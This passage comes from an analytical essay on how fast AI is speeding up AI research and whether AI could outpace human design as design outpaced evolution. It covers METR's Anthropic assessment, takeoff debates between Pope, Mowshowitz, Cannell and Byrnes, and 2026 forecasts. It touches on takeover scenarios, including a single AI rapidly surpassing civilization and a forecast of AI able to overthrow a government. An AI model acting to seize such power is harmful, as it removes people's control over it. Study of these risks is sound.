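OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than before. One team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues troubleshoot their experiments because coding agents had become so good at this. But high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, partly because the tasks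 hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Asking staff how much faster they work doesn't give a reliable answer. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct outside estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

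METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Including models from all developers lowers the overall acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same calculation then gives a factor of about 1.3 for AI.

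Lorica (2026) points out several reasons for caution in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

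Epoch AI found a similar bias in public data. The three measures where it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Twice as much progress on these measures need not mean twice as much in designing experiments or choosing what to study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

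Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He suggests that, by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors without people, is less than a year away.

The absence of a visible bottleneck is evidence, though weak at this stage, because the waiting formula implies that early gains should shrink as the faster steps take up less of the total time. If a fifth of the work can't be shortened, a team that does the rest 1.6 times as fast spends about 29% of its time on that fifth, which would be easy to overlook. If the team did the rest ten times as fast, the same steps would take up 71% of its time.

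### Mathematics, software and laboratory science

Ideas can be reliably checked faster in mathematics than in any other field, as the quick check of the Riemann proof showed, so discovery can speed up almost as much as thought does. People still take far longer to understand the results and decide which ones are worth building on. K will therefore grow more slowly if it counts results that mathematicians understand and use than if it counts all proved theorems, which AI can add very quickly.

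Software is nearly as easy to test in small pieces, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. A program can pass them all and still be confusing to use or solve the wrong problem, and the developer may find out only after releasing it. AI research uses software that runs on the company's own computers and has many clear measures of success, but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Its speed probably falls between that of mathematics and that of laboratory science.

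In laboratory science, researchers have to wait for cells to grow, materials to age and patients to respond to treatment. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Robots could run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't shorten an experiment that depends on how fast a mouse ages.

The fish-oil trial suggests that even medical research could be much faster. Its results appeared three years after Swanson published the argument, but the trial itself took only 17 weeks. If everything else had been instantaneous, doctors could have had the answer about nine times as soon. Much of the remaining time went to things other than thinking, since somebody had to pay for the trial and find willing patients. A treatment that needed four such trials in a row would take at least 68 weeks to test, unless a better-chosen first trial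 made some of the others unnecessary.

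## Whether AI will outpace human design as design outpaced evolution

The prediction that AI will outpace human design as design outpaced evolution contains three claims, and a person can accept one without the others. The claims are that AI starts with about as much knowledge as people have, that it then adds to this knowledge faster than people do, and that its lead in speed over people is as large as design's lead over evolution, which Pope put at roughly 100,000 to 1.

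| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI starts level with people | Pretraining on the written record, and some way to learn what people never wrote down |
| AI adds knowledge faster | New ideas to try, reliable ways to check them, and ways to keep the good ones |
| AI is about 100,000 times as fast | All of the above, a feedback loop that lasts through many doublings, and almost no waiting for experiments |

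Leading models cover more subjects than any person does, though specialists still know more rare facts and have better hands-on skills. This is a difference in how much they know, and it implies nothing about speed. In mathematics, AI has also begun to settle famous problems faster than people were. Most of the dispute is about how far this speedup will spread and how much faster than people AI can get. People often treat an argument for fast change as an argument for a 100,000-fold speedup.

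### Two routes to fast progress

Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly, and describes two ways it might happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could seek out its own training data. For example, to improve at bioengineering, it might run a rapid cycle of experiments and analysis and surpass human biologists.

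Both routes resemble culture, since each generation's output helps train the next. Pope still expects a smaller jump, because neither route would suddenly release a learner orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. For AI to make the same jump humans did, and for the same reason, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the AI, give it billions of times as much learning as the training around it, and let it run without supervision.

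Mowshowitz asks why an inner learner's advantage has to be in the billions. He argues that it would only need to be better at the things that matter, whether or not anyone built it on purpose. His main reply is that Pope's two routes are ones humans already use. AIs that improve AI are like people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather data for their successors are like parents and teachers preparing lessons. If an AI could do a researcher's job at computer speed and in many copies, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. He thinks AI might take over research one task at a time, but that the whole change would still take only years, which seems to him "a sharp enough left turn."

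Mowshowitz compares those years with the decades of the information age, the centuries of industry, the millennia of farming and the tens of thousands of years of culture before that. Each period is roughly a tenth as long as the one before it. If AI continues the pattern, it will bring one tenfold step, but a factor of 100,000 takes five. So he has a good answer to anyone who expects AI progress to stay near the human pace, but his series doesn't support the 100,000-fold ratio in the simple extrapolation.

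### How much the human jump counts as evidence

Pope advised ignoring evolution altogether when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz objects that if civilization had emerged gradually over millions of years, people would sensibly expect AI to improve more gradually too, so civilization's sudden rise must be some evidence for sudden improvement in AI.

In reply, Pope questioned whether the human jump is evidence that learning systems in general have some feature that makes them jump ahead suddenly. It is evidence only if the jump would have been unlikely without that feature, and Pope thinks the arrival of culture made the jump nearly certain anyway. The table shows how the human jump should change the belief of someone who began with a 20% belief in such a feature and who thinks the feature, if real, would have guaranteed the jump.

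| Chance of the human jump without the general feature | Belief in the feature after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope's position corresponds to the bottom row, where the human jump is no evidence about AI. That position requires near certainty about what caused the human jump, and Kulveit objected that nobody has it. Something like the middle row seems more reasonable, where the human case is weak evidence. Even the top row would only justify expecting some sort of jump, of unknown size.

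In any case, the size of the gap can't be much use for predicting how far AI will get ahead, because it seems to depend heavily on the method of counting. In the same reply, Pope wrote that culture made about nine orders of magnitude more learning effective, which is 10,000 times his other figure. The larger figure appears to count everything a brain learns in a lifetime, and the smaller one only the part that culture keeps.

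### Knowledge that AI has read but can't fully use

One commenter on Pope's essay accepted that culture caused the human jump but still expected AI to have one. The commenter argued that a learner gets little from what it reads until it crosses a threshold of understanding. They imagined uploading a copy of their 12-year-old self to a computer and giving it 1,000 years to study the whole internet. They doubted that this copy would produce anything useful, but thought a copy of their 19-year-old self would have at least some chance of producing something extremely useful, because it would know how to choose what to learn and how to build one idea on another. On this view, an AI that crossed the threshold would have a "culture overhang", a huge store of knowledge that it had already absorbed and could suddenly use.

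Reliability might produce something like a threshold because errors compound. If each new idea depends on the one before and no one catches the errors, a chain of n ideas is sound with probability qⁿ, where q is the chance that each step is right.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that 20 steps in a row are right | Steps before the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
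| 99% | 82% | about 70 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 700 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long. The formula makes this improvement steep but continuous, so a company that tested its models regularly would see it coming, though it could look sudden to someone who sees only finished results.

There is some evidence for an overhang, such as the stored facts that models can recall only after reasoning and the unnoticed connections between published papers. But developers have already been drawing on both for a couple of years, as models learned to reason. In response to the commenter's suggestion that an AI might suddenly learn to tell good training text from bad, another reader pointed out that developers already use models to filter training text, so the benefit should arrive gradually. An overhang would also give AI a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase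 in its rate of progress, and it would shrink as AI used it.

In an online exchange with the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, a critic made a related argument. The critic agreed that AI gets no boost from inventing culture, because it trains on the finished product. But the critic argued that if part of the human rise came from a better brain design, and today's AI lacks some equivalent, then the first system to have it will rise much faster than people did. Humans with modern brains took hundreds of thousands of years to invent writing and science, and the new system could skip that wait because the record already exists.

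Cannell answered that no such design is missing. He thinks the human brain is a primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and that even a mouse brain has all the main components of a human one. In his view, a child raised by animals would grow up to be just a clever animal. Another participant cited an experiment in which Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons, into the brains of young mice. The mice learned faster. Cannell conceded that he wouldn't have predicted this, but suspected that the cells used more energy, which faster learning might not justify in a mouse.

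The mouse result leaves it uncertain whether size explains everything. Still, the argument about skipping history is mostly about how quickly a new kind of AI would catch up with people, and pretraining already shortens that process to months. Once such a system reached the limit of human knowledge, it would have no record left to learn from and would have to make discoveries like anyone else.

### Learning without new lessons

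Byrnes imagines a designer who created the first modern humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone, and came back today. The humans have almost the same brains and have had no outside teaching, yet they now have nuclear weapons and video games. They did this by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. AI models, by contrast, have improved mostly because people gave them more data, more computing power and better training methods. Byrnes expects the real jump to come when AI can develop ideas by itself in every field, as those humans did.

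He doesn't accept that the human jump was a single step from no science to some science. He is confident that if the designer went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in Pope's second route, that you could track an AI's progress by counting its new datasets. In his own field, neuroscience, the data he needs is often already in papers that nobody has analysed well.

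Byrnes guesses that the transition will take perhaps a couple of years rather than happen within one training run. Mathematics offers the closest test of this prediction, because a proof checker does the selection that models otherwise do badly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and barely managed school competition problems in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The 2026 result on the equations of fluid flow, which settled a Millennium Prize problem, took a model 88 hours. This progress was about as fast as Byrnes's guess, but people designed the training throughout, so it wasn't the unaided learning he has in mind.

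There is much less evidence in fields without a checker. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that they still select poorly.

People already generate, select and accumulate ideas, so an AI that acquired all three abilities would only have caught up with people in this respect. Any further lead would have to come from doing these things faster, in more copies or with better judgement. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect a large change when AI learns this way, but no estimate of its size.

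### One system against a civilization

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) argues mainly against a narrower and more dramatic scenario, in which a single AI goes from the ability of one person to that of all human civilization within days or hours. He considers this possible but unlikely, because the AI would have to gain many orders of magnitude in hardware or software almost at once.

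For hardware, he counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world in 2023, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. All of them together could do

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵

operations in a day. From the computation a brain does while growing up, Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and he assumed that each further step up would take ten times as many. At the high estimate, the next step needs 10²⁷ operations, or about 12 days on every such chip on Earth. An AI that could rent only a tenth of them would need four months. At the low estimate, all the chips could manage two steps in little more than a day, but the third would take another 12.

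Companies have bought enormous numbers of chips since then, so the times are out of date. The reasoning holds up better, because a system that improves itself by training a successor has to wait for the training to finish, and its rivals use that time too.

On software, Cannell argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years trying out designs for intelligence and kept arriving at similar ones, which AI researchers have now rediscovered. He therefore thinks an undiscovered design thousands of times more efficient is improbable. He also points to video games. No programmer will get a modern game engine to run on an Atari, and good programmers got close to the limits of each new machine within a few years.

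One reader brought up Einstein, who was far more productive than an average scientist with a brain of about the same size. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences. About 100 billion people have lived, and if the brain's design allowed much greater ability, one of them should have been ten or a hundred times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He sees no sign of such a person. This is fair evidence about brains, but those brains were all about the same size and ran on about 20 watts, so it is weak evidence about machines that can be as large as a warehouse.

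Another reader objected that the same argument would imply that humans could not have far surpassed chimpanzees, whose brains are presumably efficient as well. Cannell attributes the human lead to language, which linked human brains together, and says this kind of transition happens only once. But if Hanson is right about farming and industry, it may have happened more than once. AI agents can also spread what they learn by exact copying, which people have never been able to do.

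Several readers accepted most of Cannell's case against a leap within days but still expected a slower one. One thought human and AI researchers together might improve AI software between tenfold and a thousandfold within about a year, before slow hardware held them back. Cannell himself expects an "enormous transformation" because AI can run much faster than people and never has to die and start again.

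### What a ratio of 100,000 would take

To see whether such advantages could add up to 100,000, we can imagine a research field in which AI replaces the people. The values below are invented and generous.

| Advantage | Assumption | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each copy thinks 100 times as fast as a person | × 100 |
| Copies | 1,000 copies for each human researcher, with λ = 0.75 because of duplicated work | × 178 |
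| No schooling | A copy is productive from the start, a person for about half of a 65-year span | × 2 |
| Exact copying | Nobody has to relearn or rebuild what a colleague has done | × 3 |
| All four | | × 107,000 |

The thinking could in principle go 100,000 times as fast. If duplicated work were a worse problem and λ were 0.5, the total would be only 19,000.

It would also need a great deal of computing power. A thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed do the work of 100,000 people, and the field would need a thousand such copies for each of its current researchers. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, all of OpenAI's computing power could match about 20 million researchers, enough for a field of 200 people.

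Suppose the computing power exists. The steps that thinking can't shorten then decide the result, by the same waiting formula as before.

| Share of present working time that can't be shortened | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 990 |
| 0.01% | 9,100 |
| 0.001% | 52,000 |

A 100,000-fold speed-up would cut a year-long project to just over five minutes. Even if thinking took no time, every delivery, every chemical reaction and every patient's response would have to fit into those five minutes. Better judgement can remove some experiments, as in the furnace example, and simulations can replace others. But for most things that people design, it is hard to see how the remaining physical work could be done that quickly.

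Mathematics has almost no such steps, and it provides the most extreme real case so far. A model took 88 hours to solve the fluid-flow problem, which had been open for at least 26 years, since the prize for it dates from 2000. The ratio is about 2,600. This overstates the model's advantage, because the model started with everything mathematicians had learned in those 26 years, and it excludes the problems on which similar attempts failed. If the ratio is only in the thousands for selected problems in the most favourable field, a ratio of 100,000 across all of design seems unlikely.

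### Forecasts from November 2026

Forecasters can reject that ratio and still expect very fast change. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. His stated reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, which he regards as a preview of AI research.

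Patel concedes that models have done best on well-defined problems, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes its models better. Many advances in AI have also come from combining ideas already available. A researcher Patel knows argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

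Patel answered readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had argued that most of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure, because a model will exploit any measure that doesn't capture what people want. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text outside its training data or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-generated text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields.

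That is a reasonable answer about measurement, but it leaves out the cost of testing ideas. A researcher may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether an idea lowers the prediction error, and choosing which ideas to test this way takes the kind of judgement that models have shown least.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. The main disagreement is over whether better AI software could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence and puts the chance of it happening within three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. The estimates of the return on research have the same uncertainty.

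Others hold views closer to Kokotajlo's. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano had argued against Yudkowsky that chimpanzee evolution was a poor guide to AI, so his forecast evidently doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

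Most of these forecasts describe how fast AI would progress, so they can be compared with the ratio in the extrapolation. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Erdil describes the software explosion he considers unlikely as something like ten years of progress in six months.

| Measurement or forecast | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
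| METR: Anthropic's recent progress on well-defined tasks | 2 |
| Patel: from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year | 6 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: a century of progress in a decade | 10 |
| Erdil: ten years of AI progress in six months | 20 |
| Pope: culture compared with genes | 100,000 |

Pope's ratio is still 5,000 times larger than the speedup in the explosion Erdil describes. Progress could exceed the forecast multiples, since a year at 20 times the usual pace could produce systems that speed it up further. But all the forecasts except the one of a century of progress in a decade are about AI itself, where most experiments run on computers and involve less waiting than designing a bridge or a drug.
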